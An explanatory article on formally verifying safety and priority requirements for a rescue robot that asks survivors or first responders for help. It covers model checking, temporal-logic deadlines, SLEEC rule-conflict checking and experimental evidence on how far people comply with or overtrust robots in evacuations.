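# Formal verification of safety constraints in human-robot cooperation during emergencies

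## What must a robot guarantee when it needs people's help in an emergency?

Formal verification of human-robot cooperation uses mathematics to check whether a robot that works with people will meet stated requirements for their safety. A typical emergency scenario is an evacuation in which a search-and-rescue robot finds someone who has fallen and cannot get up alone. The robot does not lift the person itself, but it can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a first responder, which here means a professional rescuer such as a firefighter or paramedic.

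Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, propose a framework for making this choice. In their scenario, the choice is difficult because the survivor is close but may refuse, or agree and then walk off, while the first responder is dependable but may be far away, and every call takes a scarce rescuer from somebody else. The people responsible for the evacuation also want certain rules to hold, such as providing help within ten minutes or helping children first. Lestingi and colleagues call such a moment a decision point, because the robot can choose between several cooperative actions and the choice affects people's safety or a scarce resource. They call a setting socio-critical when an autonomous agent must make such choices while coordinating with people whose behaviour is uncertain.

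The survivor in the example is a zero responder, an ordinary person at the scene who helps others before or alongside the professionals. *The zero responder* (Graham, Hall and Porter, 2024) traces the term to 2010, when researchers coined it to argue that emergency plans should include such people. Its main case is the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, where only one paramedic reached the room of the explosion in the first 40 minutes. Members of the public treated casualties there alongside unarmed police officers and security staff. John Atkinson, one of the 22 people who died, might have lived if someone had given him basic first aid sooner.

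The fire service arrived even later. Ashkenazi and Hunt (2019), in *You're It—You've Got to Save Someone*, cite an independent review which found that it took nearly two hours, against an average of under six minutes. They call the time between injury and professional treatment the silent response gap. They argue that the public should help fill it, partly because the United States has only about 2.9 million firefighters, police officers and ambulance staff in a population of over 320 million, and some of that population is always at the scene already. They also list what holds people back, including fear of liability, injury, infection and doing harm through ignorance. This evidence gives good reason to think that ordinary people's help matters when professionals are few, but none of it involves robots, so it doesn't show how many people would help because a machine asked.

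### A model, a property and a check

Engineers should test the rescue robot in drills, but a survivor in a real emergency may do something that no volunteer did, even in a hundred drills. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots. They recommend adding formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying what a system should do and verifying that it does so.

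Verification starts with a model, a precise but much simplified description of the robot, the people and their surroundings. The analyst then states a property, a claim about the model's behaviour that is either true or false, such as "the fallen person eventually gets help". Model checking, one of the main techniques, uses a computer to explore every behaviour the model allows. According to *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020), it either confirms that the property holds in every case or produces a counterexample, a specific run in which the property fails. Designers can use the counterexample to fix the robot or a badly written requirement.

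A common model for small problems is the transition system. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define the basic version as a finite set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state for each state and action, a starting state, and labels that record which facts hold in each state. In their running example, a robot moves between a kitchen, a lab and an office, and its actions alone determine where it is next. In a rescue, the survivor also makes moves, so Lestingi and colleagues divide transitions into controllable ones, which the robot picks, and uncontrollable ones, which it does not. The rescue scene can then be modelled with six states.

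| State | Situation | Moves the robot controls | Moves it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | A person is on the floor and a survivor stands nearby | Ask the survivor (to Asked); call a first responder (to Called) | None |
| Asked | The survivor has heard the request | None | The survivor agrees (to Promised) or refuses (to Refused) |
| Promised | The survivor has agreed and started | None | The survivor finishes (to Helped) or gives up (to Refused) |
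| Refused | Nobody is helping | Call a first responder (to Called) | None |
| Called | A first responder is on the way | None | The first responder arrives (to Helped) |
| Helped | The person has help | None | None |

The robot follows a strategy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each state and at each time. For the strategy "ask, then wait", model checking finds the counterexample Found, Asked, Refused, after which nobody comes. With the strategy "ask, and call a first responder if the survivor refuses or gives up", only three runs are possible. The survivor agrees and finishes, agrees and gives up, or refuses, and in the last two cases the first responder has to come. All three runs end in Helped, so the property holds. The call is this strategy's fallback, the action the robot takes when a person does not comply. Compliance covers the whole task, so a survivor who agrees and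 then leaves has not complied, which is why the table has a move from Promised to Refused.

A reachability property is a requirement that the system gets to a good state, such as one where the person has been helped. A safety property, in the technical sense, is a rule that something bad never happens, for instance "the robot never calls a first responder before a survivor has had the chance to help". A robot that always calls a first responder at once satisfies the reachability property in every run but always violates this safety property. A computer can check strategies one at a time or search for one that satisfies the properties, which is called synthesis.

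Researchers have applied such methods to human-robot work for some time, using far larger models. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper about robots that help people dress, cites earlier formal work on astronaut-robot teams, service robots and handing over parts in a factory.

### Three strengths of result

Guarantees vary considerably in strength, depending largely on how the model represents actions the robot does not control.

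A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the requirement holds whatever the people in the model do. Tumova and colleagues describe the underlying idea as a game on a graph, in which an adversary makes the moves the robot doesn't control and the robot needs a winning strategy. Modelling survivors as an adversary is a way to avoid depending on them, and doesn't assume that they are hostile. The plan "ask, and call if that fails" has a worst-case guarantee, because the fallen person gets help in all three runs.

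A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the requirement holds in the model with at least a stated probability. In this model, the survivor's moves are chance events. Suppose the survivor agrees with probability *q* and, having agreed, finishes the job with probability *r*. The compliance probability is then *p* = *qr*, and under the same strategy the first responder stays free for other casualties with probability exactly *p*. A requirement that this happen with probability at least 0.7 is met exactly when *p* is at least 0.7. The calculation is certain, but it doesn't show whether the value of *p* is accurate.

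A statistical estimate is a probability that comes from sampled runs of the model, with a stated error and confidence. Analysts turn to it because exhaustive methods run out of memory on large models, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues note the general pattern: the less exhaustive the method, the more complex and realistic the system it can handle. The computer plays out many random runs and counts the successes. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, set out what makes such a count trustworthy. The analyst fixes an error *ε* and a confidence 1 − *δ*, and the method must then produce an interval, no wider than 2*ε*, that contains the true value with at least that confidence. A bound from 1959 gives a number of runs *k* that always suffices:

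*k* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

This comes to 18,445 runs for an error of up to one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, and 738 runs for up to five points. Newer methods need fewer.

Many tools do not reliably achieve their stated confidence. Budde and colleagues examined ten tools that calculate how many runs are needed to estimate a probability within a given error, and only two used a method with a proven guarantee by default. UPPAAL SMC, from the tool family that Lestingi and colleagues use, had a sound default method when the user set the number of runs but an unsound one when the user set the error. In tests on average costs across 44 benchmark problems, one common stopping rule with a nominal confidence of 95% was right only 72% of the time in its worst case. Better software can fix these faults but not a wrong *p*, because the runs are sampled from the model, and taking more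 of them only gives a more precise estimate of what the model implies.

### Collisions and deadlines

Worst-case reasoning already works well for preventing collisions between robots and people who share a workspace. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) builds on a system called SARA shield. At each control step, the shield takes one time step of the robot's intended motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop. It then computes everywhere the person's body could reach before the robot has stopped and everywhere the robot's arm will pass through. If the two regions do not overlap, the robot carries out the step. If they do, it continues with the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop. Because the robot begins at rest, it follows by induction that it always has a verified way of stopping.

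This method assumes little about the person. Established versions assume that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, the figure in ISO 13855, and allow for movement in any direction. A robot that takes half a second to stop must allow for every body part moving up to a metre in that time. The proof holds even if the person is careless, confused or trying to get hit.

This makes the robot very cautious. For most of the calculation, Thumm and colleagues replace the speed limit with a learned prediction of where the person will move, plus a margin calibrated on recorded human motion. The typical region the robot must avoid becomes 7.6 times smaller, but a statistical estimate replaces the worst-case guarantee. They estimate at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in a million hours, with 99.999% confidence. To calculate this, they measured how often the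 predictions failed on recorded motion, then placed the failed predictions at about 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. The bound applies to that mix of motions, with one person present who spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. These conditions are very different from a crowd heading for an exit. Thumm and colleagues call the bound necessary but not sufficient for the industrial safety level they aim at.

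In either version the robot can always slow down or stop, and stopping removes the danger that its own motion creates.

A robot cannot meet a rescue deadline just by stopping. Suppose the fallen person must have help within ten minutes. In the state Asked, a robot that stands still and waits injures nobody, but the ten minutes keep running, and the requirement fails if the survivor hesitates for too long. A collision proof needs only a limit on how much a person can do in a given time, which physics provides, but a deadline proof needs a minimum that the person will do, and physics doesn't set one. "Ask, and call if that fails" passed its worst-case check because the property had no time limit and required only that every run end in Helped, even if that took an hour.

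Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a milder example from driving. The safest way to merge onto a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is close, but that is unreasonable on a busy road. In a rescue, waiting can itself cause harm.

In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance*, Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) test a robot that could help in evacuations. They were motivated by the July 2025 fire at Gabriel House, an assisted living facility in Fall River, Massachusetts, which killed ten residents, many of whom had limited mobility. The robot, a Toyota machine with a wheeled base and one arm, can press the button of an automatic door and drive through, use a door that someone is holding open, give way to people who want to pass, and collect items responders might want, such as a water bottle or a flashlight. It succeeded in 97 of 105 trials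 (68 of 75 on the physical robot and 29 of 30 in simulation). Most of the failures were perception errors. For example, when a person held the door only partly open, the robot sometimes misidentified it as closed and went to press the button.

Those success rates come from staged trials, with no proof behind them and no emergency under way. The robot deals with unpredictable people by getting out of their way. When somebody enters its zone, it interrupts its task in under 200 milliseconds and retreats to a standby position. It faces one deadline, a door that closes by itself after about ten seconds, and meets it by doubling its speed from 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second. Meeting that deadline depends on the robot's own movement, and the trials never required it to ask a stranger for help and wait for the answer.

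### What the model assumes about people

If a deadline depends on what other people choose to do, any guarantee that relies on their help must include assumptions about those choices. Kress-Gazit and colleagues make this point about human-robot interaction in general. They consider it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system, given how uncertain the physical world is and how much people differ. Verification can instead provide conditional guarantees. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the analyst proves that the system behaves correctly as long as its input, which here includes the person, stays within a stated specification. They see an advantage in this, because writing the model forces designers to state their assumptions, which "exposes the limits of the provided guarantees" and helps them build systems that degrade gracefully. Lestingi and colleagues likewise say that their framework's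 decisions comply with the safety requirements "under the assumptions encoded in the model".

The six-state rescue model implicitly assumes that the survivor always answers yes or no, that the robot can tell when a helper has given up, and that a first responder always arrives once called. The table has no row for a survivor who stays silent or does not speak the robot's language. If the survivor never answers, the robot can stay in Asked forever, and even the guarantee with no time limit fails. A designer can add a rule that silence counts as refusal after, say, half a minute.

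The compliance probability, *p*, is harder to correct. Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn that there is no model of a "typical" human, and that people change how they behave around a machine as they get used to it. A value of *p* that was right for office workers in a rehearsed drill may be wrong for hotel guests at night.

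## How are deadlines and priority rules written so that they can be checked?

A firefighter told to "get to her quickly" knows from experience what that means. Before a model checker can check the same instruction, someone must define what counts as getting to her and set a time limit for "quickly". Two reasonable sets of definitions can give opposite results for the same events.

### From "quickly" to a formula

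A response-time bound consists of an event that starts a clock, an event that stops it and a limit in minutes. The clock could start when the person falls or when the robot detects them. It could stop when a survivor promises to help, when a helper arrives or when the rescue is complete.

Take a run in which a woman falls at minute 0 and the robot finds her at minute 4. A survivor agrees to help at minute 5, reaches her at minute 11 and gets her outside at minute 16. With a bound of ten minutes, the verdict depends on the choice of clock:

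| The clock stops when | Counting from detection | Counting from the fall |
|---|---|---|
| A survivor promises to help | 1 minute, met | 5 minutes, met |
| A helper arrives | 7 minutes, met | 11 minutes, missed |
| The rescue is complete | 12 minutes, missed | 16 minutes, missed |

Stopping the clock when a survivor agrees to help is a poor choice, because the survivor could then walk off without ever reaching the woman who fell, and the requirement would still be satisfied. Starting the clock at the fall fits the medical need best, but it counts the four minutes before the robot detected the fall, and the robot often can't tell when somebody fell. A sensible compromise is a response-time bound, or deadline, that requires help to arrive within a stated time after the robot detects the need. This still doesn't require the helper to be of any use on arrival.

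Anyone applying the framework of Lestingi and colleagues has to choose whether a deadline is met when help arrives or when the task is complete. They describe the requirement as a maximum time before somebody provides assistance, which suggests arrival, but they also list successful completion of the task among the outcomes a requirement can demand.

Temporal logic is a notation for claims about what happens over time. Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, a study of a household robot, use a version with operators for "in the next moment", "sometime in the future" and "always in the future". None of these mentions minutes. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, and the deadline for person *i* then becomes

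□(detected*ᵢ* → ◊≤10 arrived*ᵢ*)

The box □ means "always", so the condition in brackets must hold at every moment of the run. The arrow means "if … then". The diamond ◊ means "eventually", and the "≤10" after it limits this to the next ten minutes. The fact detected*ᵢ* is true at the moment the robot detects person *i*, and arrived*ᵢ* is true once a helper is beside that person. The index *i* is easy to forget, but without it, a helper who reaches a man by the door also satisfies the deadline for a woman on the stairs.

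Adding the limit makes the requirement a safety property, because it is violated once ten minutes pass with nobody there. With a plain ◊, no amount of waiting proves a failure, since help might still come. A tool that tracks time can check the deadline by resetting a clock to zero when the robot detects the person, then verifying that the model never reaches a state in which the clock is past ten and the person is still waiting.

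This formula has to hold in every run. Lestingi and colleagues ask only for a high enough probability, and their constraint has the form

P*σ*(◊*G* ∧ cost ≤ *B*) ≥ *θ*

Here *σ* is the robot's strategy, *G* is a set of acceptable outcomes, ∧ means "and", *B* is a limit on cost and *θ* is the required probability. (The paper's own symbol for *θ* is *p*, which already stands for the compliance probability here.) If cost is minutes since detection, *G* is "a helper has arrived", *B* is 10 and *θ* is 0.95, a strategy can pass even if it misses the deadline one time in twenty in the model. Cost can also count uses of a scarce resource, so the same form can express "no more than two calls to first responders".

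### Four meanings of "children first"

Lestingi and colleagues say that *G* can also stand for prioritising vulnerable people. But the rule "children first" has at least four meanings, and not all of them describe a set of outcomes.

Under a strict priority rule, nobody may start rescuing an adult while a child is waiting. In temporal logic this is □(start_adult → ¬child_waiting), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not", and a checker can test it on a single run. The rule forbids only starting a rescue, so a helper who is already carrying an adult may finish. A designer who wants the helper to put the adult down and turn to the child needs a different formula, □(child_waiting → ¬helping_adult).

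A milder version requires the robot to take the child first only if doing so would save both people. This version is harder to check because a run shows only what happened. The checker has to use the model to work out whether taking the child first would have saved both.

Under the best-chance rule, the robot picks the strategy that gives the child the highest probability of rescue. This rule is an objective, and no single run can violate it. A tie-break rule compares strategies on another measure, such as the expected number of people rescued, and uses age only when they tie.

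The differences appear when one helper has two people to rescue. Suppose an adult and a child both need help and each rescue takes four minutes.

- With time to spare, both can hold out for twelve minutes, and the helper is certain to stay. Either order saves both.
- With a bleeding adult, the adult has only six minutes, the child still has twelve, and there is a 30% chance that the helper leaves after the first rescue. Taking the child first saves the child but never the adult, whose rescue would end at minute eight. Taking the adult first saves the adult for certain and the child with probability 0.7, which is 1.7 people on average instead of 1.
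- With a heavy beam across the child, time is plentiful and the helper will stay, but there is only one attempt at lifting the beam. The helper alone succeeds half the time. If the helper frees the adult first, the two of them together succeed 90% of the time.

| Rule | Time to spare | Bleeding adult | Heavy beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting rule | Child first | Child first | Child first |
| Both-saved rule | Child first | No instruction | No instruction |
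| Best-chance rule | Either order | Child first | Adult first |
| Tie-break rule | Child first | Adult first | Adult first |

The beam is the most awkward case because the waiting rule sends the helper to the child at once, which lowers the child's chance of rescue from 90% to 50%. Anyone who asked for "children first" is unlikely to have wanted that. The both-saved rule gives no instruction here only if "would save both" means "would certainly save both". If a 50% chance is enough, it also sends the helper to the child. Somebody also has to choose that threshold, and whether ranking people by age is fair is a separate question.

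### When the deadline and the priority rule collide

Rules that are reasonable individually can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the robot detects an adult at minute 0 and a child at minute 4, each with a ten-minute deadline. The only helper becomes free at minute 5, needs one minute to walk to either person or between them, and spends five minutes treating each.

If the helper goes to the child first, the child gets help at minute 6. Treatment ends at minute 11, and the helper reaches the adult at minute 12, two minutes late. If the helper goes to the adult first, the adult gets help at minute 6 and the child at minute 12, eight minutes after the robot detected the child. Both deadlines are met, but the helper breaks the waiting rule. No strategy satisfies the waiting rule and both deadlines. The both-saved rule avoids this conflict if "save" means meeting the deadline, because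 going to the child first does not meet both deadlines.

One way to resolve the conflict is to rank the rules in strict order. The robot keeps only the strategies that do best on the top rule, then among those keeps the ones that do best on the next, and so on. If the deadlines rank first, the helper goes to the adult, whereas if the waiting rule ranks first, the helper goes to the child and the adult waits too long. The ranking lets the people responsible see in advance which rule the robot will compromise.

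Strict ranking has a serious weakness when the top rule is about probabilities, because no gain on a lower rule can make up for even a tiny loss on the top one. If the top rule is to make the child's chance as high as possible, a strategy that raises it from 98% to 98.1% is chosen even if it cuts the adult's chance from 90% to zero. Requiring "at least 95%" instead avoids this, because both strategies then pass and the next rule decides between them, but someone has to justify the choice of 95%.

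### Rules with exceptions

The requirements for a rescue robot would come from several people, many of them unfamiliar with temporal logic. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for such people, called SLEEC after the five adjectives in the title. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped to design its rule language. The paper's main example is a firefighter drone that looks for a fire at a warehouse, reports the location to a human operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives.

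A SLEEC specification first declares events, such as CameraStart, and measures, such as personNearby, whose values the drone can read at any time. The rules have the form "when *trigger* then *response*". "Within" sets a deadline for the response, "otherwise" gives a fallback if the deadline passes, and "not" forbids an event for a stated time. "Unless" introduces a defeater, a circumstance in which the usual response no longer applies and another may replace it.

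Getir Yaman and colleagues include this rule to protect the privacy of bystanders, who should get a warning that the drone is filming:

> when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome

To give the rule an exact meaning, their tool translates it into tock-CSP. CSP, short for communicating sequential processes, describes a system by the sequences of events it allows. The timed version adds an event called tock, which marks the passing of one unit of time (a second, in this tool). The translated rule waits for CameraStart and reads personNearby immediately. If nobody is near, it goes back to waiting. If somebody is, it continues as

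(SoundAlarm → Skip) ▵₂ (GoHome → Skip)

In this notation, the arrow means "and then", Skip means "finish", and ▵₂ switches from the left side to the right after two tocks. If the alarm sounds after one tock, the drone has obeyed the rule, and the rule applies again at the next CameraStart. If two tocks pass without the alarm, perhaps because the loudspeaker is broken, the drone must go home.

It is easier to see in the translation than in the English that GoHome has no deadline of its own, so a drone that hovers for an hour before leaving has not broken the rule. Similarly, a rescue rule such as "ask a survivor within 30 seconds, otherwise call a first responder" would set no deadline for the call, and the designer would need to add a second "within".

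Defeaters can form a chain. In another drone rule, the drone must sound the alarm when it starts its camera, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must go home. A second defeater removes both requirements if the temperature is above 35°C. The last defeater that applies determines the outcome, so this single rule strictly ranks a likely fire above a bystander and a bystander above the alarm.

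The order has to be explicit because "unless" is ambiguous. According to *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), some earlier formalisations treat it as "or". Under that reading, a care robot that should open the curtains unless the user is undressed has to make "open or undressed" true. If the rule also has an exception for a highly distressed user, the result depends on how the conditions are grouped. When the curtains stay closed for a user who is undressed but calm, "open or undressed or distressed" is true, but "(open or undressed) and (open or distressed)" is false. The paper avoids this problem by rewriting each rule as an ordered series of cases.

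SLEEC cannot express everything in "children first". Getir Yaman and colleagues do not allow "not" without a time limit, because it would disable an action permanently. The waiting rule has no fixed time limit, since it should apply exactly as long as a child is waiting. A designer could forbid adult rescues for five minutes whenever a child is waiting, but the ban would continue even if somebody saved the child after one minute. SLEEC also cannot express the best-chance rule, because the language has no probabilities, though its developers plan to add them.

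### Finding conflicts and redundant rules

The SLEEC tool looks for a conflict between two rules by running their tock-CSP versions side by side, so that any event they share must happen in both at once. The FDR model checker then searches for a point at which nothing can happen.

One drone rule forbids GoHome for five minutes after the alarm sounds, because there may be people at the home base. Another requires GoHome within one minute if the battery is critical and the temperature is below 25°C. FDR finds a run in which the battery becomes critical at 20°C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. When the one-minute deadline arrives 47 seconds after that, the second rule requires the drone to go home immediately, but the first rule still forbids it. The model then allows no further event, not even the tock that marks the passage of time, so FDR reports a deadlock.

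If two rules require different responses to the same critical battery level and neither sets a deadline, each can block the other's response forever while time keeps passing. The tool therefore also searches for points after which only tocks, the events that mark the passing of time, can occur.

A rule is redundant if another rule already forbids everything it forbids. For example, a requirement to sound the alarm eventually is redundant if another rule requires sounding it within two seconds.

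Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts to write rules for the drone and combined their 13 rules with four of their own. The tool found eight conflicting pairs and 22 redundant pairs among these 17 rules, and the experts agreed that all were real problems. Nine rules remained after revision. A second set of 21 rules, for a robot that helps people dress, had three conflicts and six redundancies. Those three conflicts arose because experts wrote the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities, not because they disagreed deeply about values.

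The next step is to check a model of the robot against the surviving rules. For the dressing robot, this revealed a conflict similar to the rescue problem. The design required the robot to get a call through to support within 60 seconds of the user falling, if the user had consented to such calls. But another rule gave the user two minutes after an abandoned dressing attempt to agree to try again before the robot called support. If the user fell and the attempt was abandoned at the same time, the robot couldn't meet the 60-second deadline without breaking the two-minute rule. A domain expert decided to relax the 60-second deadline. There is a good case for letting the fall cancel the two-minute wait instead, because someone is lying on the floor. The checker proves that the two requirements can't both hold, but people have to decide which one to change.

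Comparing rules alone also misses conflicts caused by a shortage of helpers. "Reach the adult within ten minutes" and "reach the child within ten minutes" share no events, so the tool skips the pair as trivially consistent. But the rules conflict if one helper has to do both and can't reach both people in time. Detecting this conflict requires a model of the scene.

Long deadlines make the checks slower. The 21 dressing rules gave 49 pairs to compare, and with the experts' original deadlines the conflict and redundancy checks took no more than 2,300 seconds in total. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made every deadline eight times longer, the redundancy check had not finished after six hours. Every measure can change at each tock, so each extra second multiplies the possibilities. A ten-minute deadline is 600 tocks of one second. If the only times in the rules are 30 seconds and ten minutes,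 20 tocks of 30 seconds would be enough. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest this kind of saving but had not yet implemented it.

Other researchers use logic solvers to check rules written in the same language. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) breaks complicated rules into simpler ones whose combined size grows only in proportion to the original. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work and lets users test a whole set of rules for five kinds of fault. In one example, a smoke alarm sounds while a person who has not consented to a call to the emergency services is on the floor, and one rule blocks the response that another requires. The tools found 40 faults in 233 rules that eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and a safety analyst, wrote for various systems.

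The insufficiency check, one of the five, would be especially useful in a rescue. The user describes an outcome that must not happen, and the tool searches for a run in which the robot obeys every rule but the outcome happens anyway. If a team's deadline rule stopped the timer when someone promised to help, and the team entered "ten minutes after detection, nobody has reached the person" as the outcome to avoid, the tool could find a run in which a survivor agrees to help and then walks away. The check works only if someone thinks of the outcome first.

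*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies these methods to a conflict in health monitoring, where a user at high risk asks the system to stop tracking vital signs and to keep the matter private. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses large language models to help people understand and debug rules that FDR checks. A language model's explanation can be wrong, so the verdict should still come from FDR.

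### Priorities and interruptions in a household robot

In an earlier study, Dixon and colleagues checked the behaviours of a robot that follows strict priorities. The robot, a Care-O-bot, works as a butler in a suburban house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. Its default set has 31 behaviours, each with a fixed priority between 0 and 90. The robot runs one behaviour at a time, choosing the one with the highest priority among those whose conditions hold. Some behaviours are interruptible, meaning the robot drops them if something more important comes up.

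Dixon and colleagues translated the behaviours by hand into a model with 130,593 reachable states and checked seven properties, each in under 13 seconds:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open and the user doesn't know, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then announces it | False |
| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge alert | True |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False |
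| The same, once the robot has selected the trip to the kitchen | False |
| If someone is on the sofa with the television on, and an hour has passed since the robot's goal of watching television was last active, it eventually comes over and suggests watching | False |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | True |
| If the fridge alert becomes due during a trip to the kitchen, the robot drops the trip at the next step, unless it is moving the tray | True |

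Dixon and colleagues expected all seven results. The fridge alert has priority 60 and answering the doorbell has priority 70, so the doorbell can keep the robot from ever starting the alert. Once the alert has begun, nothing can interrupt it, so the robot finishes it. A trip to the kitchen has priority 40 and can be interrupted, so the robot may never complete a trip it has begun.

Under the waiting rule, an adult may likewise never get help if the robot keeps finding children or cannot reach a child waiting behind a fire. In that case, "the adult eventually gets help" is false, and the robot misses any deadline for helping the adult. The study also suggests that a priority rule should specify what happens to a rescue already under way, because the fridge alert and the kitchen trip got different verdicts for that reason.

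The model behind these proofs has almost no timing. Dixon and colleagues left out delays of a minute or less and tracked the television condition in steps of 15 minutes, so their model could not be used to check a ten-minute deadline. They also let the sensors change arbitrarily, so the doorbell could ring at any moment. An earlier model of the same robot had assumed that the doorbell never rang and that the person in the house triggered one behaviour at a time. None of the properties proved in that model could be proved in the new one. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, a companion study of the Care-O-bot, also refined its model of the surroundings three times to make it more accurate and its results more persuasive.

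## How likely are people to do what the robot asks?

Researchers can't create a real emergency to measure the compliance probability *p*, so the evidence comes from how survivors of past disasters treated each other, from staged evacuations in which volunteers could follow a robot, and from medical emergencies in which a drone brought equipment for bystanders to use. Each differs in an important way from a robot asking a survivor to help a stranger.

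### Why strangers help each other

Shared danger often makes strangers help each other, and the social identity approach, a theory in social psychology, offers an explanation. In *The IDEA of Us*, Gavidia-Calderon, Kordoni and colleagues use it to design software for a rescue robot. The theory holds that people have a personal identity and several social identities, each from a group they belong to, and that the situation determines which one guides their behaviour. In their example, a software engineer acts as a software engineer at a conference, but as a fellow survivor towards the neighbours when a flood hits the street. People tend to treat members of their own group better, so a stranger's chance of getting help depends on whether others see the stranger as part of their group at that moment.

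Passengers waiting in a station are usually only a physical crowd, people who happen to be in the same place. A fire can give them a sense of common fate and turn them into a psychological crowd, whose members feel that they belong together. They then help each other and expect help in return, whatever their earlier differences. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues cite research that found most zero responders behave this way after a major incident. A minority never develop the shared identity and put their own safety first.

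"Most" is too vague to give *p* a value, and the research concerns help that survivors gave each other without a robot asking. A robot may not count as a member of the group, but it asks on behalf of someone who does. That may matter more, though this is a guess.

People may also need time before they can respond. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that few people panic in an emergency and most follow directions closely. But it also cites a psychological model in which about 75% of evacuees do nothing at first because of sensory overload and denial. A survivor who doesn't answer the robot in the first minute may be stunned rather than unwilling, and could well agree a few minutes later.

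### Following a robot to an exit

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would obey a robot in a mock fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher controlled a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

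The volunteers then sat behind a closed door, completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot in the smoke, lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

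All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. In some exploratory tests of other kinds of failure, an experimenter told the volunteers that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave safely through the door they had come in by. Only an error during the emergency itself made anyone stop following the robot.

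All 26 people followed the robot, but this doesn't show that everybody would. If each person follows with probability *f*, the chance that all 26 do so is *f*²⁶, which is 5% when *f* is 0.89. The data are therefore compatible with one person in nine ignoring the robot. For the 13 who had seen it fail, the same calculation gives an *f* of 0.79, which is compatible with about one in five ignoring it.

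The study recruited 42 volunteers across all its tests, most of them college students, and a larger sample of the same kind would still leave doubts about the setting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists alternative explanations that the researchers raised. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Younger people may also trust technology more. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how the emergency is staged.

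A later experiment found slightly lower compliance. Nayyar and colleagues paid volunteers $50 each to read a paper in an office and set off the smoke alarms after four minutes. A remote-controlled robot gestured towards the door and led them towards a more distant, unfamiliar exit. Twelve of the 14 people in this version of the experiment followed it (86%), but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 98%.

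Nayyar and colleagues used the video recordings to train a model that predicts where an evacuee will be a quarter of a second later. They left out the two people who didn't follow the robot. This makes sense for a model of how followers move, but using it in an evacuation simulation without adding refusals in effect sets the probability of following to 1.

Compliance is hard to study partly for ethical reasons. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) note that a convincing fake emergency can put participants at risk if they panic, while an unconvincing one produces doubtful data. They designed a virtual-reality experiment with two versions, one with a fast-spreading fire and one with an active shooter. Participants learn beforehand that they may leave by any exit without the robot, and they see it make two obvious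 navigation errors before the emergency starts. This design addresses the concern that people follow the robot only because they think the experiment requires it, though participants still know they are in virtual reality.

*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), another virtual-reality study, compares ways for robots to yield to evacuees. Most of its participants were under 35.

### Helping a stranger at a machine's request

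Someone who follows a robot to an exit is trying to get out anyway and believes the robot knows the way. Carrying an injured stranger takes time and strength, may mean staying in the smoke, and mainly benefits somebody else. The 26 out of 26 result therefore can't be used to estimate *p* for the rescue request. A person who trusts the robot completely may even prefer to follow it outside rather than help.

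*A Matter of Height* (2025) examines a request that takes time and effort to fulfill. The researchers gave participants a task on a computer and then told them that the experiment was over. While participants waited to receive their credits, a robot brought in a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The researchers counted how many questions people agreed to answer for a short robot and for a tall one. Because participants thought the experiment had ended, they had less reason to comply just to finish it. The count also measures partial compliance, which a yes-or-no measure misses. But nobody was in danger, and the need for answers was less serious than an injured person's need for help.

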